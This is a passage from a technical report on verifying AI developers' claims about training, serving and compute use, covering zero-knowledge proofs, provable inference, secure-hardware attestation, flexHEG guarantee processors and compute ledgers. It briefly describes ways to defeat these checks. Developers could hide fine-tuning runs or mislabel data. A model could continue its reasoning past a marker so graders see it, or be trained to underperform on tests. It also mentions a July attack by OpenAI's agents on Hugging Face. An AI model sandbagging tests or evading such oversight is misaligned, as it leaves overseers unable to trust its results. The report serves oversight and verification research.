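If the developer proved each training step separately, a million steps would produce a million proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with recursion. Checking a proof is a computation, so the developer can prove that it did the check correctly. After step 2, the developer proves that the step was correct and that the proof for step 1 passed its check. After step 3, it does the same with the proof for step 2. The latest proof therefore covers every step so far, and the verifier can discard the earlier ones.

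Kaizen, a system for proving training cryptographically, was tested on VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. The proof is 1.63 MB and the verifier checks it in 130 milliseconds, however many steps the run has. Producing the proof took 15 minutes per step, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursive proofs. At that speed, a single pass through 50,000 images would take 3,125 steps and about a month of proving.

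Liu and Sharma cite another system that takes less than a second per update for a network also with 10 million parameters. For language models, researchers have concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Liao and colleagues prove that the forward pass, the gradient and the update were computed correctly for models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that proving one step at that size takes about 250 seconds on an A100 GPU.

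Akgül and colleagues also prove LoRA steps and fold them into a single proof. They report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step at 2,048 tokens, and a final proof of 4 to 6 MB that can be checked in under 200 milliseconds. The whole-number arithmetic raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2 to 3 per cent. If the invented company declared a LoRA fine-tuning run on 10 billion tokens, with 2,048 tokens in each proof, it would need about 4.9 million proofs. Even if each step of a 100-billion-parameter model took no longer to prove than the steps they report, 100 GPUs would need between 9 and 18 days.

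Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to prove every gradient computation for a large language model with current techniques, so in *zkLLMPoT* they prove a test result instead. The company commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves how well the committed model predicts them. The company cannot tune the model to the test, because it fixes the weights before it sees the texts. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, and checking took under half a second. These times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. The method could show that a model scores well on an auditor's safety questions without revealing its weights, but it doesn't show which data or procedure produced the weights.

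Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a full pretraining run can be proved if the verifier checks only a sample of the computation. Under their proposal, the company hashes intermediate results during training while monitors record the traffic between its machines. The auditor later picks steps and individual numbers, and the company proves that those numbers follow from the committed weights and data. The proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including rounding, rather than an integer version. If 1 per cent of a matrix's entries were wrong, checking 4,605 random entries would miss the error only about once in 10²⁰ tries.

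They estimate this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of the increase comes from making the GPUs give repeatable results. They expect a working prototype to take about three years. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It also depends on unsolved problems, including how to produce a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient computation at a useful scale.

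### What a perfect proof would leave open

If the company could prove its entire pretraining run, the proof would show that every step used documents from the committed set. It would catch the hidden fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens, which sampled re-execution could easily miss, unless the company had included those tokens in the set under a false description. But if staff had entered pirated books as "licensed from vendor X", the proof would still pass, because the computation on those books was correct. Akgül and colleagues' system can enforce quotas on what the training draws from the dataset, but it relies on the labels in the manifest.

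An auditor can test some labels without seeing the text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a design called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves the training once. To answer an auditor's later questions, the developer runs an agreed function on the committed data or weights and proves the result. For example, the auditor could ask how many documents a public classifier marks as fiction, or search for close paraphrases of a book, which exact-match proofs cannot find.

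A proof that the training steps were computed correctly also does not show that the starting weights were random, so the verifier must still require the data-derived seed that Choi and colleagues proposed.

Like any record of the declared run, the proof would not reveal other models trained on the same cluster. The company could also fine-tune the declared model after proving its training, then deploy the altered version. That version would not match the commitment, but customers would notice only if they could check which model was answering them.

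### FlashProve and the model that answers customers

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that lets a provider prove which model wrote a reply. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. A customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply without seeing the weights.

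The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are used for any one token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes. The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof of about 19 MB for each request of 1,024 tokens. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no GPU.

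Producing the proofs takes far more work. One H100 GPU handled about 110 tokens per second, using 72 times the GPU time that vLLM, a common program for running language models, needed to process the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

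Anthropic lists several limits of FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models. It hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but that proof does not cover the fast checking program that most people would use. The commitment can also be used for only about 16 million requests. Song (2026) explains the general reason in *FlashProve-Next*, a single-author preprint: each proof exposes a few points of the encoded weights, and enough points would let an outsider reconstruct them.

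The proof may also cover less of a reply than a customer expects. According to Solberg, who built a competing system, it checks only one token by default, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a complete one. FlashProve can check every token, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that doing so made no measurable difference to speed.

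### Why an honest provider can fail the check

FlashProve proves a whole-number, 4-bit version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their scores. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software with the whole-number model, and none matched its top choice at every position. On ordinary text, the two versions disagreed on 6.8 per cent of tokens in one test set and 9.4 per cent in another. At the lower rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. A failed proof could therefore result from either a substituted model or normal rounding.

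One solution is to serve the whole-number model itself. Solberg's Sable defines every rounding step and random choice exactly, and proves a complete reply, including where it stops. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, chose the same top token as the 16-bit version only 86.3 per cent of the time, though two related models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights.

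FlashProve can instead accept tokens that are not the model's top choice, within set limits, but then the proof does not establish how the provider generated the text. Song leaves the provider's normal software unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of its computation to within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes about 6.6 times as much proving. Song expects most real cheating to be coarser, such as sending a request to a smaller model, which would make the whole reply fail.

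A serving proof supports a claim about training only if the commitment in the training record and the one customers use refer to the same weights. Ticong notes that customers need to get the model's identifier from someone other than the service they are checking. A verifier that has examined the training record could publish that identifier. But the invented company's record ends with a 16-bit checkpoint, while FlashProve commits to a 4-bit version, so the verifier would also have to repeat the conversion or ask for a proof of it.

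FlashProve could not handle the company's model if every parameter is used for every token, as the FLOP estimate assumed. If it could, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of active parameters, one GPU would take about 55 seconds to prove a 1,024-token request. Proving 10 million requests a day would occupy over 6,000 GPUs. The verifier could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, chosen after the company has committed to its replies. If 1 per cent of the replies came from another model, 300 proofs would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one of them, and would take under five hours on one GPU.

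### When to prefer proof to re-execution

The table compares the two methods on the company's pretraining run, which takes about a week on 10,000 GPUs running at their theoretical speed. The middle rows assume that someone could prove training at FlashProve's ratio of 72 to 94, which nobody has done. The last row uses an estimate from Baker and colleagues, quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, that existing proof methods need about 500,000 times as much computation as training.

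| Check | Computation, as a multiple of the run | Time on the full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run 298 of 100,000 segments | 0.003 | 30 minutes |
| Re-run 294 of 10,000 segments | 0.03 | 5 hours |
| Prove 298 of 100,000 segments | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.5 to 2 days |
| Prove 294 of 10,000 segments | 2.1 to 2.8 | 15 to 19 days |
| Prove the whole run | 72 to 94 | 500 to 650 days |
| Prove the whole run, existing methods | 500,000 | 9,500 years |

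A verifier that can secure a small cluster and look at the weights should re-run samples of pretraining. Liu and Sharma's fingerprints and occasional replays slowed training by at most 1.19 times for a model of 2 billion parameters, and no proof of training has overhead nearly that low. A proof is worth the extra computation when the verifier must not see the weights or data, as with a rival state or a customer, or when many people need to check the same claim, since anyone can check a proof on an ordinary computer but needs GPUs and a copy of the secret weights and data to re-run a segment. If the claim only has to hold against an honest but careless company, a signed report from secure hardware needs far less computation, though the verifier must trust the chip's maker.

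Proof also suits small computations where a few false steps would matter, such as a short fine-tuning run or a safety test on the finished model. It may also suit the company's claim about its graders. If a grader is a language model, scoring an answer is ordinary inference, and the company could prove that a grader it had committed to gave the recorded score to an input that contained the answer without the chain of thought. Proving every score in a long reinforcement learning run would take too much computation, but once the company has committed to its log, the verifier could choose a few hundred scores for it to prove.

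## Attesting the training code with secure hardware

An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, about which code ran on that chip. It takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof because the verifier relies on the chip's signature instead of a mathematical argument. Proving the company's whole pretraining run cryptographically would take at least 72 times as much computation as the run itself.

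Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave or trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts this area, keeps out all other software, including the operating system, and hashes the code it loads there. It then signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to one the manufacturer built into the chip. A verifier who has approved the code and knows its hash can confirm remotely that a genuine chip loaded exactly that code.

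Attestation also suits training that is hard to repeat. Re-running reinforcement learning requires exact arithmetic and stored copies of every web page the model used. Attestation requires neither, because the verifier checks the program instead of re-running it.

### From code review to signed record

Suppose the invented company runs a short reinforcement learning job and wants to show that its automated graders never saw the chain of thought. The job trains only small LoRA matrices, so it fits on one server with eight GPUs.

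The company gives the verifier the source code of the training program and the grader, and a list of everything else that will run in the protected area, such as the operating system, the GPU driver and the machine learning libraries. The verifier traces how text reaches the grader, checking that the program removes the reasoning from each answer before passing on the rest and that the full text has no other route to the grader, such as a shared file. The verifier then builds the software from the source code and hashes the result. The company's build must match the verifier's byte for byte, so both sides need the same compiler versions and must leave out details such as the time of the build.

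When the company starts the job, the server's processor hashes the software as it loads. The verifier sends a new random number, and the processor returns a signed report, called a quote:

quote = Signₖ( H(code), r, H(p) )

Here k is the chip's signing key, H is a hash function, r is the verifier's random number, and p is a public key that the program generates inside the protected area. The random number stops the company from sending an old quote. The program keeps p's secret key in protected memory and signs its later records with it, so one quote can cover the whole job.

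The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer and compares the reported code hash with its own. It also checks that the program is not running in debug mode, which would let the operator look inside it. The GPUs need their own reports because most of the training runs on them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, in which a GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the chain of reports passes every check.

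The program then reads the starting weights, tasks, grader and settings. It hashes each file while loading it into memory, to stop an operator from swapping the file between the check and its use. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) takes the same precaution. During training, the program logs every input to the grader. At the end it signs a record like "Code A started from weights B, used tasks C and grader D, and produced weights E. Log F contains everything the grader received."

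The verifier compares B with the last checkpoint in the pretraining record and E with the model that customers use. Without these comparisons, the company could present a genuine record of a job whose result it threw away.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Duddu and colleagues assume that the developer controls everything on the machine outside the enclave, including the operating system, and may use that control to cheat. The verifier therefore doesn't have to trust the developer's administrators, but must still trust several other parties.

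| Party | What the verifier relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Makers of the processor and GPUs | Chips that isolate and hash code correctly, and certificates for genuine chips only |
| Factories and shippers | Chips that nobody has altered |
| Code reviewers | Finding any hidden function in the program |
| Suppliers of the other software | An operating system, driver, compiler and libraries without back doors |
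| Data certifiers | Accurate descriptions of the datasets |
| Whoever houses the server | Keeping people from tampering with the chips |

Trusting the chip makers is hardest when the verifier is a rival state. A US regulator may be willing to rely on Intel and NVIDIA, but the Chinese government has little reason to. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Opening and altering thousands of chips is implausibly expensive, whereas a back door added during design or manufacture would be in every chip from that production run.

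### What runs today, and how fast

Laminator is a working prototype that applies attestation to model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their models. Separate enclaves measure a dataset, train a model, test its accuracy and fairness, and produce its answers. After training, the signed statement is

Sign( "proof of training", H(model), H(architecture), H(dataset), H(settings) )

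Each enclave's statement includes hashes of the files it handled, so a verifier can link the statements. For example, the verifier could confirm that an answer came from a particular model and that this model was trained on a dataset with a certain ratio of men to women.

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on an Intel processor with six models of about 12,000 to 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to the training time. In the longest job, which took 59 hours, they added about an eighth of a second. But the baseline was the same job running inside the enclave, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the enclave. Attesting single predictions added proportionally more time, and for the smallest model it took about 40 times as long as the prediction. Attesting a signing key once and using it for every later answer, as in the example above, cut the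 extra time from about 30 milliseconds to less than one.

For large models, the enclave has to extend to the GPUs, which NVIDIA calls confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without this protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters was 10 to 13 per cent slower with the protection on, and the whole slowdown came from encrypting the data that passed between the GPUs. Serving a model was 1 to 3 per cent slower with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40 per cent slower with standard software.

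An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger slowdown. With protection on, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, so the GPUs had to exchange gradients at every step. They passed the gradients around a ring in many small messages, which each GPU decrypted and re-encrypted. Combining the gradients into larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about threefold. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the studies split the work between GPUs differently.

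A slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent would add about a day to the invented company's week of pretraining. However, none of these tests went beyond a single server, and the company's cluster has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), NVIDIA's early version did not support jobs across several servers in April 2025. Asad and Grunseid did not measure links between servers and expect them to be harder to protect efficiently. The evidence is therefore strongest for jobs that fit on one server, such as a small fine-tuning run, a grader or a safety test.

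Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are already building products on this hardware, which aim to provide a credible record of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processor and GPU sign a session key and the software that loads first. The session key then signs all code and data that load later. An auditor still needs the full logs to find out what the signed hashes refer to.

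The newest standard, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), covers AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, announced it on 25 August 2026. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). A TRACE record links the environment an agent ran in to its software, the policies that applied, the types of data involved and the tools it used. The standard builds on existing internet standards for the format of the claims, the roles of the parties and the logging of records in a public ledger.

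OPAQUE argued for the standard by citing the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It said the attack showed that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls were in force. Reinforcement learning often involves agents working in sandboxes, so a TRACE record might document parts of such a run. But the standard was not written for training, and to support the invented company's claim it would need additions such as the hashes of checkpoints, the graders' inputs and the scores.

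### What a valid signature can miss

Attested code can still load bad data, because the enclave hashes and signs files whether or not they are labelled correctly. Laminator relies on outside certifiers to vouch for where the data came from, much as a provenance log relies on a seller's signed list of files.

Approved code can also contain hidden behavior. A training program and its libraries may run to millions of lines, and a reviewer may overlook one that changes what the program does when a certain value appears in the settings. The verifier can reduce this risk by measuring the settings along with the code, forbidding the program from loading additional code, and approving only a small program with few functions.

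Even code written in good faith may not do what its reviewers expect. Duddu and colleagues warn that attestation guarantees which computation ran, but not that it was correct. For example, the invented company's program removes everything before the marker that ends the model's reasoning. If the model learns to continue its reasoning after the marker, the grader will see that reasoning and the signed record will still be valid. The verifier could at least find the problem by reading samples from the log of what the grader received.

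A developer can also run other software on the same chips without attestation, and the signed record would not reveal it.

People with physical access have broken secure chips, and Petrie and Aarne noted that NVIDIA did not claim its system could withstand sophisticated tampering. A stolen signing key would be especially damaging because its holder could sign a record of a job that never ran. Forging the record of a small job might take only one compromised server, even if Ansari is right that attacks on individual chips don't scale. For a run on the whole cluster, the verifier could list all the chips in advance and demand a report from every server, so a forger would need many keys.

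A cloud provider, instead of the developer, could house the server and check its use. Petrie and Aarne consider this workable for domestic regulation. But the provider would have a commercial interest in keeping the developer as a customer, and rival states may not agree on any provider.

Sensors and seals can help when the developer houses its own machines. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors use tamper-evident seals that could be adapted for servers. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat seals across a large share of a data centre without being noticed. Power meters are a separate check, since a record of a 50-hour job should match 50 hours of heavy electricity use.

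The verifier can also inspect the chips. Random inspections work well against widespread tampering, but a sample of 60 of the company's 1,250 servers would have less than a 5 per cent chance of including any particular one. For a small job, the verifier should instead choose which server runs it, seal that server before the job starts and examine it afterwards.

### A separate processor in a sealed case

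A more ambitious approach adds a second processor to each AI chip to monitor what the chip does. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this a flexHEG in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Their report is the first of three on the idea commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency.

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof case would enclose both. If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key, and could also permanently disable the chip. According to Petrie and Aarne, a case that visibly shows tampering is enough for checking past conduct. A promise about future conduct requires a case that disables the chip, because otherwise a developer could openly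 break the case and keep using the chip.

As a model trains, each guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work, stating which data came in, how the chip processed them and what came out. The receipt would travel with the result to the next chip, whose guarantee processor would add its own. The processors could combine thousands of detailed receipts into one short statement, such as "these weights come only from data in the committed set", and release only that statement. If a question is too vague for an automatic check, an inspector could read the detailed receipts in a controlled room.

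The guarantee processor would record the chip's work even when a developer ran software that ordinary attestation doesn't cover. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above an agreed size.

The design also aims to reduce the need to trust chip makers. The guarantee processor would be small and open source, so that other countries could examine its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. They would also like the guarantee processor to recompute a small part of the AI chip's work, about 1/192 for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so that the verifier does not have to trust the chip's calculations.

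Besides the amount of computation in a run, the receipts could support several kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the receipts would show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Hashes of all the data that shaped the weights | Auditing the data without revealing them |
| Procedure | Whether certain techniques were used, such as reinforcement learning | Defining the technique precisely enough for an automatic check |
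| No other training | Everything that every chip did, including idle time | Every chip needs a guarantee processor |
| Identity | Which weights answered a request, and with which safeguards | Outputs that people use outside the system |
| Test results | That a particular model took a test, while its weights and the questions stay secret | Models trained to underperform on tests |

Petrie and colleagues propose combining the receipts from every chip to show that an operation did not take place, since a single receipt cannot show this. If the recorded work and idle time add up to the chips' full capacity, and none of the work belongs to a forbidden training run, the chips cannot have carried one out.

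Attestation can rule out hidden training only if it covers every chip. Four ordinary servers with 32 GPUs, or 0.3 per cent of the invented company's cluster, could do the hidden fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens in just over two days at their theoretical speed. It would help if the guarantee processors encrypted the weights so that only other chips with guarantee processors could read them, because the four ordinary servers would then have no usable weights to fine-tune.

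Petrie and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. A guarantee processor can't detect how people use a model's output, and some ideas of safety are too imprecise to check automatically. A developer could also disguise the results of outside computation as training data, or build a large system from several models that each stay below a limit. The researchers think some of these problems are solvable and are confident that some version of the design is feasible. Early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules.

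### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
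| Power monitoring to detect large computations | Currently deployable |
| Attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that can withstand a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Attestation of AI training for regulators or treaties | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG receipts and claims | Requires R&D |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and part of the reasoning is out of date. Ansari argued that NVIDIA's protection could not cover multi-GPU jobs, but two months later Asad and Grunseid reported training on eight GPUs. The lack of tests across many servers and the vulnerability to physical attack still support the lower rating for large training runs.

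In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion paper on governing models in use, added rough times to the same scale. A "near-term" mechanism needs about 2 to 3 years, and one that "requires R&D" needs about 5 to 10.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction. But for a version built into new AI chips, they expected design changes to take 1 to 4 years and older chips to remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. By that estimate, even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, the new chips would not have displaced the old ones until sometime between 2029 and 2033.

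Adding the guarantee processor to existing machines would be faster than building it in. The most promising place for it is the network card, which already handles the data passing between servers and can be replaced by data centre operators. An add-on is easier to separate from the AI chip than a built-in part, so it depends more on the sealed case.

Waiting for better hardware is also risky. Governments could require such features today because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, and that new manufacturers in other countries could supply chips without guarantee processors before the technology is ready.

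## Accounting for all the compute

Even if the invented company's declared run passes every check described so far, the company could have trained other models on the same cluster, and the declared run's files would not show it.

A compute ledger lists what all of a developer's chips did over a period, so that a verifier can compare the listed work with the total the chips could have done. In 90 days the company's 10,000 GPUs deliver 21.6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU available for one hour. If the GPUs reach 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, the declared pretraining takes about 4.2 million GPU-hours. The company has to explain the other 17.4 million, and its ledger might look like this.

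| Entry | GPU-hours (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Declared pretraining | 4.2 | 19% |
| Post-training | 1.4 | 6% |
| Generating synthetic data | 2.1 | 10% |
| Experiments for later models | 3.0 | 14% |
| Serving customers | 6.6 | 31% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 0.9 | 4% |
| Safety research | 0.9 | 4% |
| Idle | 2.5 | 12% |

If the verifier can confirm these entries, too few GPU-hours remain for a large hidden run. The ledger's errors limit how small a run it can rule out. A second pretraining run as large as the declared one would need another 4.2 million GPU-hours. But fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each may be enough to change how a model behaves, and it takes only about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is one GPU-hour at full speed or two and a half at 40 per cent of full speed.

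### Two ways to count a training run

Compute suits this kind of accounting because chips are physical objects with known speeds. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few aspects of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon. The most detailed guide to counting compute is *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It gives two methods.

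The company's declared figure comes from a rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens. It counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which in a mixture-of-experts model are far fewer than the total. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula underestimates the total by only about 6 per cent. The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

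The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of GPUs × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the GPUs achieve. The company's run took 17.4 days, or 1.5 million seconds, so the product is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 1.5 × 10⁶ × 0.4, which is again 6 × 10²⁴.

Most of the uncertainty here comes from utilisation. Language model training typically runs at between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive or for earlier calculations to finish. A verifier who knew only the number of GPUs and the hours could therefore put the company's run anywhere from 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total also depends on the number format, since a GPU can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. When jobs in different formats share a GPU, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming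 the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

The two methods usually agree, differing by at most a factor of two where both are available. The formula based on parameters and tokens can estimate compute before training starts and attribute it to particular techniques. But it requires the model's design and dataset size, which developers prefer to keep secret. The hardware method needs less sensitive information and works for any kind of training. Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators.

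### Which computation the law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that its model poses no such risk.

The invented company declared 60 per cent of that threshold, so its legal duties would change if the true figure were twice its estimate. They could also change with the definition of training compute, because the Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training without specifying exactly what to include. Erben and colleagues propose counting everything that contributes directly to updates of the final model's weights. Reinforcement learning would count in full, because the answers that the model writes depend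 on its weights at that moment. The compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic text would not count, because the text exists independently of the run and can train other models.

Suppose the company's post-training took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one of its older models used 3 × 10²⁴ to write synthetic text. Under this definition, the total is 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Counting the synthetic text raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, support counting it because they list synthetic data generation among the techniques that improve a model before release.

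Exemptions can also encourage companies to relabel work as exempt. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for standards that are hard to game and do not discourage companies from managing risks. If a standard counted every safety test, for example, a company near the threshold would have a reason to run fewer. Erben and colleagues still advise against exempting training done for safety, because it often also makes a model more capable.

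A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows the model will meet the threshold once it commits its cluster to the final run, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then it has tested its settings on smaller models and can predict its utilisation. A few months earlier, when it is still designing the model, its estimate is far less certain.

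A 2023 US executive order set a higher reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning towards it. The invented company is well below this threshold under any of the definitions.

A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. The largest training runs use four to five times as much compute each year, while better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Erben and colleagues propose raising the EU threshold regularly so that it continues to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

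### Checking the entries a developer declares

Lifland (2026), like Baker and colleagues, separates checking declared uses of compute from ruling out hidden ones. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, he argues that auditors need both checks for nearly every rule that slows or restricts AI development, even one that never mentions compute. If a rule made companies wait before using a new model internally, a company could break it by running the model on hardware the auditor didn't know about.

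For declared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for both estimates and compare them. The regulator could add a third, based on the electricity the run used, since the Act already requires developers to document energy consumption. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This margin is so wide that a company could train with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, declare 6 × 10²⁴ and stay inside it. The inputs also all come from the developer, so the comparison is much better at catching mistakes and careless lies than a consistent set of false figures.

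When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can supply independent figures. Providers already record how many chips each customer rented, for how long, and how they were connected, because they bill for this. Thousands of GPUs on a fast shared network for several weeks almost certainly mean a training run. The records give only an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have left some chips idle. This method doesn't work for a company that owns its cluster, as the invented company does, and a customer can split a run among several providers. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so an EU regulator would also need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation from developers.

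Baker and colleagues describe a stricter form of accounting for use between rival states. Inspectors would re-run samples of the declared work on jointly secured clusters. They would then add up the compute that the declared work requires and compare it with a total estimated from power meters and other sensors in the data centre. If the samples are genuine and the two totals match, the declared work accounts for all the estimated compute.

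The hardest part is working out how fast the declared work should have run. If the company says its pretraining ran at 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 60 per cent, it needed only 2.8 million of the 4.2 million GPU-hours it declared. It can use the other 1.4 million for a hidden run, which at 60 per cent utilisation could be half as large as the declared one. The verifier therefore needs its own estimate of the best utilisation that model could achieve on that cluster, and of the power the cluster would draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Their proposals also cover only uses of thousands of chips over several months, not small runs.

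### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a three-part scheme in which the chips themselves keep part of the record.

- Firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it in a form that the operator can't alter.
- The developer keeps a training transcript for every run, so that it can later show which run produced any logged weights.
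- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large stock without snapshot firmware.

An inspector chooses chips at random, reads their logs and asks the developer to explain each hash by producing weights that match it and the transcript that leads to those weights. The inspector then checks the transcript by the methods for testing a single run, such as re-executing segments and testing for the declared data. A hash that the developer can't explain is evidence of an undeclared run. Because the weights must be exactly those that were on the chip, the developer must either save them at each snapshot or be able to recreate them bit for bit.

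Inspectors can check for large runs by sampling GPUs instead of inspecting all of them. Suppose a second pretraining run occupies 2,000 of the company's 10,000 GPUs for the whole 90 days. If the inspector reads the logs of 11 randomly chosen GPUs, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of them was used for that run.

The small fine-tuning run would probably escape detection. It would take about 19 minutes on one server with eight GPUs. If each GPU saved a snapshot at a random moment once a day, the chance of any snapshot falling within the run would be about 10 per cent, so an inspector who read every log in the cluster would miss the run about nine times out of ten. More frequent snapshots would improve the odds of catching it, but the developer would have to keep correspondingly more records to explain them.

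Erben and colleagues think the scheme could be very effective against both false reports and undeclared runs. But they say the technology does not exist yet and would need a worldwide effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers. The attested chips described in the previous section could provide some of that technology.

### Power, telemetry and network traffic

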